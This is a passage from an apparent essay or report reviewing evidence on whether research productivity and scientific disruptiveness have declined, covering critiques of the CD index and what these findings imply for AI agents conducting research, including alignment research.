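The objection only partly applies to the medical cases. Life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years each decade, so Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved rather than percentage growth. For new drugs, they counted approvals. Research effort on drugs rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, and approvals per unit of effort fell 5-fold. In these fields, each researcher seems to achieve less even in absolute terms, if the counts are good measures of effort and results.

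### Counting patents instead of growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which first circulated in 2025. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them, so anything that weakens growth looks like a shortage of ideas. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of farmers who do not buy better seeds because they have not heard of them or think them risky. Yields would stagnate even if seed researchers were doing excellent work.

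Fort and colleagues therefore asked separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. They linked American patents to census records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Adjusting for consumer prices is cautious because wages usually rise faster, so adjusting for wages would have shown a smaller rise in research input and a larger rise in patents per unit of it.

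They also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Returns to extra spending have therefore risen, though they are still less than proportional. On these figures, a firm that doubled its research spending would have obtained 20% more patents in the earlier period and 39% more in the later one. These are correlations within firms, while the λ in the idea production function describes a whole field, so we can't use them directly as estimates of λ.

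The evidence also supported the second link, since firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker. This association was strongest in the most recent years. The growth that firms had in common, after accounting for patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Between 1977 and 2017, patents accounted statistically for just over a quarter of the sales growth of patenting firms. In the last decade of that period, patents still added to sales growth, while the common factors reduced it.

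The teams disagree partly because they studied different firms. Among publicly traded companies, Fort and colleagues also find fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. But those companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from a majority to less than a third. Bloom and colleagues' sample of publicly traded firms, which leans toward manufacturing, misses much of this shift.

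Patents may be a poor measure of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret, the law changes, and patents vary greatly in importance. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Citations and breakthrough patents per research dollar also ended higher than they began, though breakthroughs rose sharply and then fell back in between. They also argue that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened, and it did not. They acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

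Their own results are also less uniform than the title suggests. They tested for a decline in patenting common to all firms after accounting for research inputs, and found one in only 2 of 18 versions of the test. But one of those two used the simplest measures, patents granted and research spending, and in that version the number of patents grew substantially more slowly than spending alone would predict. Asterisk reports another awkward finding by the same team, that the stock market now places a lower value on the average patent. The magazine takes this as a sign that markets reward good ideas less than they used to, but it could equally mean that the ideas are worth less.

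The two teams' main findings can both be true. If patents count additions to knowledge, then patents per unit of effort correspond to θ · A^φ (with λ = 1). In Romer's model, where φ is 1, they should rise in proportion to the stock of knowledge. If the stock doubled while patents per unit of effort rose by half, φ would be about 0.58. If the stock quadrupled with the same rise in patents per unit of effort, φ would be about 0.29. In either case, each researcher finds more ideas, but percentage growth still gets harder to sustain. Fort and colleagues note that more research raises the flow of patents but not necessarily the growth rate of the stock. They find that the national stock of patents has been growing faster in percentage terms, which counts against a steady decline. On Bloom and colleagues' definition, though, productivity would be constant only if that growth rate had risen in proportion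 to research effort.

Weaker markets may explain why growth has been disappointing recently, but not why adding so many researchers failed to speed it up before the early 1990s. The drag on growth that Fort and colleagues identify begins after that point, while Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen without faster growth since the 1930s.

The dispute matters for AI because it changes what extra researchers would achieve. Goldschlag, who worked on the patent study, and Ozimek argue that if low research productivity is the main constraint, then millions of AI researchers are what the economy needs. If the main constraint is instead how ideas spread between firms, demographic change or regulation, AI could produce many more ideas without a productivity boom. Alignment research doesn't have to raise anyone's sales, so some of these obstacles don't apply to it, but developers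 still have to adopt its findings.

### Research that takes decades to pay off

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to the timing in Bloom and colleagues' calculation, which divides growth in one period by research effort in the same period or, for crops, in the few years just before. Alston and Pardey argue that agricultural research takes years to produce a new variety, farmers take years to adopt it, and eventually pests evolve or better varieties replace it. The standard models in their field spread the effect of a year's research over 35 or 50 years, with the effect rising to a peak and then falling to zero. These models add up past research, weighting each year's research by its current effect, to get a stock of useful knowledge, and relate productivity to that stock.

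But a delay alone can't produce the decline that Bloom and colleagues found. If results take 20 years and effort grows steadily by 4.3% a year, the American average, then effort 20 years earlier is always 42% of current effort. Using the earlier figure multiplies measured productivity by 2.4 in every year, which leaves the trend unchanged. Correcting for the delay changes the trend only if effort grew unevenly, and it can then make the decline either faster or slower.

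Alston and Pardey found that American farmers were adopting about eight new wheat varieties a year in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at around 200 from the 1970s on, and real spending rose only moderately. But their preferred measure of input, the stock of past research, grew nearly fivefold between 1970 and 2017. This measure accounts for the delay between research and its results, and it makes wheat breeding look less productive than counting scientists does. New varieties per dollar of that stock fell until the early 1990s and then levelled off, but they have risen since about 2000.

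Wheat research looks productive here because Alston and Pardey count varieties, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure yields. Yields have risen by a roughly constant amount each year, so their percentage growth has slowed, even as the number of new varieties has soared. This could mean that each variety contributes less, but Alston and Pardey would answer that breeders have to keep replacing varieties just to prevent yields from falling, and that farmers now plant varieties suited to more local conditions. The two teams also disagree about input. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort on wheat seeds rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009, which is hard to reconcile with Alston and Pardey's flat number of breeders, even if the two counts cover different kinds of work.

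The argument from decay is stronger than the argument from delay, but it supports the finding that growth takes rising effort. In Alston and Pardey's model, constant research spending eventually produces no productivity growth, because all of it goes into replacing knowledge that has stopped being useful. Sustained growth then requires rising effort even if scientists are as good as ever at producing new varieties.

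A review of 492 studies found the economic return on agricultural research to be as high as ever. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it could still have fallen, because a 1% improvement is worth more money in a larger industry.

### Who becomes a researcher

Some of the decline in research productivity may have occurred because researchers are less able on average, not because ideas are harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers would be less able on average.

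Ekerdt and Wu used earnings to test whether the average ability of researchers had fallen. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal, as one would expect if their abilities had become more varied. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability in research fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

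Bloom and colleagues' method should already adjust for some of the decline in researchers' average ability, since lower-paid researchers count for less. But they calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of graduates. If the average graduate has also become less able, that income has risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability, so dividing by it overstates growth in the effective number of researchers. They acknowledge the problem and report similar results when they divide by national income per person instead. Ekerdt and Wu's simple headcount grew in line with Bloom and colleagues' effective number, which suggests that the adjustment removed little of the effect.

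Research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s. If the average researcher's ability halved, that would explain a factor of two and leave a factor of four for other causes. This dilution of talent matters for long-run forecasts because it stops once the share of workers in research stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu account for it separately and predict long-run growth 1.85 times as fast as the usual method does.

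Ekerdt and Wu's (2026) estimate depends on inferring ability from pay, so in a supplement to the paper they also compared inventors by the decade of their first patent. Among patents granted in the same year, those of inventors who started in the 2010s received over 40% fewer citations per inventor than those of inventors who started in the 1980s. The later group had less experience when they obtained those patents, and Ekerdt and Wu caution that this may explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that new inventors now have more to learn before becoming productive.

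### What the critics accept

At least for the United States, the critics' own figures strongly support the claim that a given rate of growth takes more research than it used to. Alston and Pardey, using a different price adjustment, found that American productivity growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the 42-fold fall they quote from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper. They write that they would have "much less quarrel" with a paper that claimed only that exponential growth was getting harder. Fort and colleagues find that research spending tripled after 1977 while sales per worker kept growing at roughly the same rate.

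The reason is much less clear. Besides the explanations above, Bloom and colleagues suggest that established companies may have moved toward defensive research, which protects their market position but adds little to growth.

The main estimates set λ to 1, so the β in the table is calculated as if harder discoveries caused the whole fall in productivity. If λ were 0.5, duplicated work from an 18-fold increase in effort would by itself lower research productivity by a factor of 4.2. Harder discoveries would then account for the remaining factor of 4.2, and β for chips would be about 0.1 instead of 0.2. Both combinations of λ and β fit the history of chips equally well, but a company that suddenly had ten times as much research labour would gain far less from it if λ were 0.5.

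## Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Growth rates and patent counts don't distinguish a discovery that overturns a field from one that refines it. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure that difference and reported in *Nature* that papers had become far less "disruptive" since 1945, and patents since 1980. More than 300 media outlets covered the finding. On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a critique attributing most of the decline to missing data, along with a reply in which Park, Leahey and Funk maintain that a large decline remains.

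### How the CD index works

Their measure, the CD index, uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaced the work it built on. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the paper and stop citing its references. If it strengthens earlier work, they should cite both. To score a paper, take the works that appear in the next five years and count three groups:

- F: works that cite the paper but none of its references
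- B: works that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- R: works that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later works cite a paper but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The paper's score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If the first two numbers were swapped, the score would be −0.4. Scores range from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive).

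Important papers can have low scores. Kohn and Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure, which made existing theorems more useful, scores −0.22, while Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced rival models, scores 0.62. Both led to Nobel prizes. A paper can also score high with little influence, because the index depends on the relative sizes of the groups, not on how many works they contain. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper cited by only three later works can score 0.33 if two cite it without its references and one cites it with them.

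The score also depends heavily on R, which has little to do with the paper itself. Suppose the paper in the first example had also cited a famous method that 990 other works cite. If nothing else changed, R would rise from 2 to 992 and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.004.

Missing references have the opposite effect. If a database records no references for a paper, no later work can count toward B or R. The formula becomes F/F, which is 1 if anyone cites the paper and undefined if nobody does. So if a database lost the reference list of the paper that scored 0.4, all eight works that cite it would count toward F, and its score would rise to 1. A paper that scored −0.4 would also rise to 1.

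### The decline reported in 2023

Park, Leahey and Funk calculated scores for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and for 3.9 million American patents. They repeated the analysis on 20 million papers from four other databases. Average scores fell in every field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

| Field | Average at the start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
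|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences (from 1945) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Papers, physical sciences (from 1945) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications (from 1980) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 79% |
| Patents, drugs and medical (from 1980) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 92% |

Most of the decline came early, and for patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005. The decline also appeared in three leading journals and among Nobel-winning papers, so an increase in weak papers could not explain it. It persisted when the team used other versions of the index and adjusted for the growing number of citations.

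They also found that titles came to use a narrower range of words, and that verbs such as "produce" and "make" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "use". This evidence doesn't depend on reference lists, but it is hard to interpret. The proportion of distinct words tends to fall in any growing body of text, because common words recur, and fashions in academic titles change for many reasons.

The three researchers doubted that fields were simply using up their easy discoveries, because the decline looked similar in every field and easy discoveries would probably run out at different times in different fields. This argument is reasonable if the decline is real, but an error that affected old records in every field would also make the decline look similar across fields.

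### Records without references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mainly at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), traced the decline to such an error. The team noticed that the 2023 study's charts of the score distribution showed no papers or patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped the 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this highest score from the charts, although the averages included them.

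Only 4% of the papers and 5% of the patents score 1, but nearly all other papers score close to zero, so the ones at 1 have a large effect on the average. If a third of the records from an early year had no references, and so scored 1, and the rest averaged zero, the average for that year would be about 0.33. As records became more complete, the average would fall toward zero even if scientists kept doing the same kind of work. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

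They then randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references, and opened the original documents. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did have references.

The 2023 study included checks that might have caught the problem. One was a regression that adjusted for the number of references. It assumed that each additional reference had the same effect on the score, so it could not capture the jump to 1 for papers with no references. When Holst and colleagues added a variable for having no references, the share of variation in papers' scores that the regression explained rose from 15% to 95%.

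Another check compared the real citations with randomly shuffled ones. The shuffling kept each paper's number of references, so a paper with none still scored 1. Holst and colleagues found that average scores in the shuffled data fell almost exactly as they did in the real data.

### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) ran the critics' regression on their own data in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of their reply in *Nature*. Papers' predicted disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, about the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). Patents' predicted score fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

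They also object to the critics' data. Web of Science is not freely available, so Holst and colleagues used an open database, SciSciNet, for much of their work on papers. The share of papers without references is nearly three times as high there as in Web of Science. According to INSEAD, the business school that employs Park, one in five items in the critics' sample is not research. These include editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books, many of which cite nothing because they have no reason to.

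This objection weakens the 93% figure in particular, because the sampled papers came from SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found 48 of them in Web of Science, which had recorded references for 45. The 2023 study had excluded the other three. The sample therefore shows that SciSciNet is missing many references, but it doesn't show that most of the 972,161 Web of Science papers were errors. The patent sample is stronger evidence because it came from the same source the 2023 study used.

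Holst and colleagues do have evidence from Web of Science, because removing the papers with the top score of 1 flattened the trend there too. But they couldn't tell which papers had no references, so they removed every paper with that score, including any whose score was correct. The Economist reports that the two sides still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science analysis properly. Checking a random sample of those 972,161 papers against the originals would do a lot to settle the matter.

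Park and colleagues also point out that some works without references really are disruptive. Their example is founding patents in biotechnology, such as the one on monoclonal antibodies, which cite no earlier patents because there was little to cite. But a missing reference list is poor evidence of disruption. The formula gives a forgotten paper with no references and one citation the same perfect score as a founding patent.

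The two sides' numbers are closer than their press releases suggest. The fall of 0.082 that remains for papers is about a fifth of the original fall in the two fields in the table, though the comparison is rough because the regression also adjusts for other changes. VUB can therefore say that "almost the entire decline" disappears, while INSEAD says that the decline is still large. Holst and colleagues also softened their title for publication in *Nature*, from saying that artefacts "are the hidden drivers" of the decline to saying that they "can partially drive" it. They argue that the 2023 study gives no reliable basis for believing that science is becoming less groundbreaking, but they don't claim that it is becoming more so.

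Whether 0.082 is large depends on the comparison. Statistical significance is little help, since almost any difference is significant with more than 20 million papers. Park and colleagues also express the decline in ranks. With SciSciNet's own scores, which leave out papers without references, the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than women's share of research teams rose on the same scale. However, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) object to using percentiles in similar work, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change in score produces a large change in rank. The comparison with Nobel winners avoids this problem, but it is meaningful only if the index tracks scientific importance, and other researchers' tests of that have had discouraging results.

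### Patents that cite older patents

For patents, a simpler explanation is that the 2023 study counted only citations to patents from 1976 onward, when the machine-readable American records begin. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) gives the example of a patent from 1980 that cites 13 earlier patents, all from between 1958 and 1974, and so was recorded as citing none. All 11 citations in a patent from 2003 were counted, because the oldest patent it cites is from 1987.

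In the study's data, 38% of patents from 1980 had no references. Restoring the older citations reduced that share to below 2% and lowered the average disruptiveness score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. Macher and colleagues calculate that the cut-off accounts for 88% of the reported decline. When they moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996, a steep fall in disruptiveness appeared just after the new date each time, which is hard to explain unless the cut-off causes it.

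Missing references also cast doubt on the fall of 0.155 that Park and colleagues still find for patents. The critics' regression identifies patents with no recorded references, but not patents missing only some of them. If a patent from 1980 cited ten patents from before 1976 and one from 1978, the data would contain one reference out of eleven, and the model would treat the list as complete.

Macher and colleagues also counted citations to patent applications, which became common after a change in American law. With both corrections, average disruptiveness fell slightly between 1980 and 2016 and has been roughly stable since 2005. The number of highly disruptive patents (those scoring above 0.75) more than doubled. It rose nearly twentyfold in information technology and did not change for mechanical patents.

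### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, scores from different decades would be hard to compare, because authors now cite many more works. Petersen and colleagues report that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. They call the resulting growth in citations "citation inflation".

Its effect on the index is easier to see if we rewrite the formula. Let k be R divided by (F + B), the number of works that cite only the references for each work that cites the paper. Then

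CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / (1 + k)

The part in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1, while k has no upper limit. In the first example, k is 2/8 = 0.25 and the score is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. As reference lists get longer, each earlier work receives more citations, so k rises and scores shrink toward zero. If k rose to 1, the same paper would score 0.25, although later works had cited it in exactly the same way.

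Petersen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a growing scientific literature. When reference lists lengthened at the historical rate, average disruption scores fell about as much as in the 2023 study. When they stopped the lists from lengthening partway through, the decline reversed.

They also found a natural experiment in the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some articles in a longer, online-only format but reviewed them the same way. These articles had about 39% more references but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

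Park, Leahey and Funk had anticipated the problem in 2023. One of their adjustments subtracts the number of references in a paper from R, but R can be far larger than the number of references. In the earlier example of a paper that cites a famous method, subtracting 30 references from an R of 992 would leave the score at about 0.004.

Petersen and colleagues adjusted for reference lists, citations and team size in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, and found almost no trend in disruptiveness, with a slight rise after 2005. This is good evidence about recent decades but little evidence about the earlier ones, when most of the reported fall took place. They also left out papers with fewer than ten references, which avoids the errors Holst and colleagues found but may exclude some disruptive work.

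Citation inflation cannot explain the whole decline. A larger k moves a score closer to zero but never changes its sign, which depends only on whether F is larger than B. One study of 41 million papers found that the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. But the number of references recorded for each paper also affects this share. A paper with 50 references is more likely than one with 7 to share at least one of them with a later work by chance, which moves that work from F to B. Missing references in old records move works from B to F.

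### Other evidence of a decline

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists that study of 41 million papers among 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five authors. Many of the studies apply the same index to the same records, although INSEAD describes the evidence as "more than 100 independent studies". The inventory lists 27 that use either Microsoft Academic Graph, a large open database, or SciSciNet, which derives from it. Park and colleagues criticise SciSciNet for missing references. If longer reference lists or incomplete old records bias the index, repeating the calculation on similar data will repeat the bias.

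The studies that don't use citations are more informative, because missing references can't explain their results. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that new firms displace established ones less often than they used to, though a firm can keep its position for reasons unrelated to science.

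The inventory also includes studies of cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, which measure how closely each item resembles earlier and later ones. Some of these studies may have a problem like the one in the patent data. The car study begins in 2014, so its earliest models have few predecessors in the data, which could make them look unusually original.

The results conflict for AI, the field closest to alignment research. One study in the inventory found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades. Wu and colleagues suggest that exceptions to the decline often occur in young or fast-changing fields. Alignment research is both, so the average for all of science would be a poor guide to it even if the index measured disruption well.

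### Whether disruption is a measure of progress

All of this assumes that a high disruption score identifies the kind of breakthroughs people worry are lacking. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues tested this in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (2026) by asking researchers in Norway which of their own papers they considered groundbreaking. The final sample had 1,214 papers by 459 researchers, who called 27% of them groundbreaking. Leibel and colleagues compared papers by the same person so that differences in modesty would not distort the result. The groundbreaking papers scored slightly lower than the others on the standard index. A version of the index that is less sensitive to stray citations showed no clear relationship.

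Authors may misjudge their own work, and the survey didn't define "groundbreaking". The papers were also all from 2015 to 2018, and half of them had scores between −0.005 and 0, which made it hard for the index to separate good from ordinary work. Earlier tests that used prizes and expert opinion gave mixed results, and some found that high scores correlated with originality. But the new result is a reason to doubt that a fall in average scores means a fall in important discoveries.

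Country rankings are also hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation. Larrègue and Gingras examined the data behind a 2026 study in *Science* that linked disruption to younger scientists. Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of disruptive papers, while China came 66th with 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index reflects the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, whose authors may replace internationally known references with local ones. Databases also cover some literatures poorly, and a reference missing from a database affects the score as if the author had never made it.

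*Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic objection that science progresses mainly by accumulation, and that even revolutions usually keep much of what came before. Newtonian mechanics, for example, survives as a special case of relativity. The paper cites an analysis of 761 major discoveries, most of them prize-winning, which found that nearly all developed cumulatively. If this objection is right, a field could be making excellent progress with disruption scores at or below zero.

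Newig and colleagues also describe several ways a paper could score as disruptive without being disruptive. It might give an old idea a new name, fail to mention the work it repeats, or be a famous paper that people cite out of habit. It might also summarise earlier research so well that later authors cite only the summary, even though a summary consolidates earlier work. They offer these as hypotheses and have not measured how common each one is. They expect them to matter most in fields with little agreement on theory or method, and social science papers do have the highest average scores. Conceptual alignment research also lacks such agreement, so a high score there could reflect disagreement about what to cite as easily as a breakthrough.

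### What a forecaster can learn from the index

The average disruption score can fall even if the number of breakthroughs stays constant. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.009. If the field grows to 10,000 papers a year and still produces only 10 that score 0.9, the average falls to 0.0009. Similarly, the 2023 study found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously.

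Even a constant number of highly disruptive works would discourage anyone who hopes to multiply discoveries by adding researchers. Park, Leahey and Funk suggest that there may be a fixed "carrying capacity" for such work, perhaps because a field can only reorganise itself around so many new ideas at once. If so, a laboratory that added thousands of agents might get many more useful refinements but no more breakthroughs. The evidence for a fixed capacity is weak, however, because the count of highly disruptive works includes every record that scored 1 because its references were missing. These errors seem to have been more common in earlier decades, so they could hide a rise in the true number. Macher and colleagues found such a rise in patents after they restored the missing citations.

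A forecaster also cannot use the index to estimate φ or λ in the idea production function, because it measures neither progress nor effort. The number of papers is a poor substitute for effort, since researchers can divide the same work into more papers. The measurements by Bloom and colleagues are much better evidence that progress takes more research than it used to, because they compare effort with results.

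The index also doesn't show which step of research is slow. Average scores could fall because researchers have run out of new ideas, because experiments have become too expensive for anyone but established teams, or because reviewers reject results they cannot easily check. AI agents would help with some of these problems much more than others, but the citations could look the same in each case.

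For alignment, a low disruption score might be a good sign. Suppose one team publishes a remedy for sycophancy and ten others test it on new models, find where it fails and improve it. Developers need this work before they rely on a remedy, but it would count as consolidating because later authors would cite the original remedy along with the tests.

Automation would also change the index directly. An agent can search far more literature than a person and could add dozens of relevant references to each paper it writes. If agents write a large share of papers, these longer reference lists will probably move scores closer to zero, whether or not the agents have good ideas.

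## Why research gets harder and whether AI researchers would face the same causes

Citation patterns and growth rates show that research has changed, but not why. Economists and sociologists have proposed several causes, and AI agents would avoid some of them much more easily than others.

### The easiest discoveries come first

The "fishing out" of easy discoveries, which lowers φ, depends on the field being studied, so AI agents would face it too. Epoch AI (2025) gives an extreme example from software in *GATE*, a model of how AI automation affects the economy. For a fair number of standard algorithms, running time already grows with problem size as slowly as theory allows, so no researcher, human or AI, can improve that growth rate.

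However, the difficulty of a discovery depends on who is looking for it. A team of agents can routinely try ten thousand variants of a training method, which would be tedious for a person, and AI systems have recently proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Even an old field may therefore contain many discoveries that are easy for agents, and agents could make fast progress until those ran out too.

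It is hard to tell how much of the past decline this cause explains. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily between 1948 and 2014 (correlation 0.974) that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of effort from the effect of past progress. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no influence on productivity growth (p = 0.13). Few people would believe that hypothesis, and if effort matters about as much as Bloom and colleagues assumed, their conclusion that discoveries have become harder stands, but these data cannot establish that assumption.

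### More to learn before contributing

As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that people respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, and that narrower specialists then need larger teams. He found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, age at first invention varied little between fields.

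A late start matters because people don't make up for it. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that major innovators had not compensated by becoming more productive after early middle age. If a researcher's productive years used to run from 25 to 50 and now start at 30, the researcher loses a fifth of them. The loss is larger if people are most able when young.

AI agents avoid most of this burden because a developer trains a model once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge of many fields. Even older AI tools may have lightened the burden for people. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. Junior scientists who used it took an estimated 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others, and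 papers that used AI had 19% fewer authors. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the tools.

Agents still have to catch up on discoveries made since their training ended, and they lack know-how that a laboratory never wrote down. A more serious problem is that the people who supervise them still face the burden of learning. If agents produced in a month what a field used to produce in a year, a supervisor would have to learn twelve times as fast to keep up. Plans for automated alignment research that rely on people to judge whether the evidence of safety is good enough would reach this limit first.

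### Duplicated work

Duplication is one reason to expect λ to be below 1. The best software data that Erdil and colleagues found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, for which they estimate λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 31%, and ten times the effort makes it only 2.5 times as fast. They measured effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day, which includes tests of unpromising changes, so duplication is probably not the only reason the estimate is below 1.

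Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people and ChatGPT proposed product ideas. In the most extreme case, the design of a toy, only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each agent picks an idea at random from a pool of M equally likely ones. The expected number of different ideas that N agents pick is

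M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^N]

With a pool of 1,000 ideas, 100 agents would try about 95 of them and 1,000 agents would try about 632, or 6.6 times as many. With a pool of 100 ideas, the same increase in agents would raise the number tried from 63 to 100, or only 1.6 times as many. Over that range, the results correspond to a λ of about 0.8 for the larger pool and about 0.2 for the smaller one.

Agents that share a forum, as Wen and colleagues' agents did, can avoid picking an idea that another agent has already taken. But even with perfect coordination, 100 of the 1,000 agents would cover the pool of 100 ideas, and the other 900 would have nothing new to try. They would need a wider pool, which might come from using several different models, from giving each agent a different starting point, or from people. Some repetition is also useful, because an independent replication is one of the better ways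 to catch a mistake.

### Crowded fields

A field can also produce good new ideas and fail to notice them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two ways this could happen. Readers with too many papers fall back on comparing each one with famous work, and so overlook or reject papers that don't resemble it. New ideas also compete for attention, and when too many arrive at once, none holds it long enough to spread through the field.

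They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table shows what their fitted trends predict for fields of different sizes.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | under 1 year |
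| Share of papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |

The last row has the same problems as the CD index. The first row is better evidence but may exaggerate the effect, because the leading papers in a small field have fewer citations, so a few more or less can reorder them. The times to reach the top suggest that papers in a huge field succeed immediately or not at all, instead of gaining readers gradually as authors find them in other papers' references.

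Large fields also tend to be older, so age could explain some of the pattern. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they adjusted for time, but they don't claim to have ruled out other causes. They also found that experienced researchers cite famous papers more often as their field grows, which suggests overload is a better explanation than how their generation was trained.

Agents can read far more than people, and AI search may already be helping people look beyond the famous papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and identified authors who had started writing with a language model. Compared with similar authors who had not, these authors began to cite works that were about four months newer and slightly less cited, and they cited books more often. These effects are small, and the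 method can't establish that the models caused them.

The same authors also posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the repository. Readers could once treat sophisticated writing as a rough sign of quality, but in papers written with AI it was associated with a lower chance of publication. Readers therefore have more papers to choose from and fewer quick ways to choose. Agents could do some of the sorting, but someone still has to decide which results deserve scarce computing power or should be used in training a real product. A laboratory that ran thousands of alignment agents could, within a few months, face the same attention problems as a huge field.

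### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Crowding would be worse if AI also drew researchers toward the same topics. Hao and colleagues looked for this in 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980, of which 311,000 used AI. They used a language model to map the papers so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how much of the map equal-sized samples covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.6% less than samples of papers that did not. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. Some of the papers that did not cite each other were extremely similar, which suggests that their authors unknowingly repeated work.

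Abundant data seemed to attract AI users more than a topic's popularity or funding did. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) likewise found that AI-based research was concentrated in a few topics. Its collection of 227 million works also covered the social sciences and humanities. Journals also retracted AI-based research more often than other research in most fields outside the physical sciences and engineering.

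These findings don't mean that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, and adding a cluster of AI-assisted papers to a field doesn't remove its other papers. Also, most of the AI they studied was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than language models.

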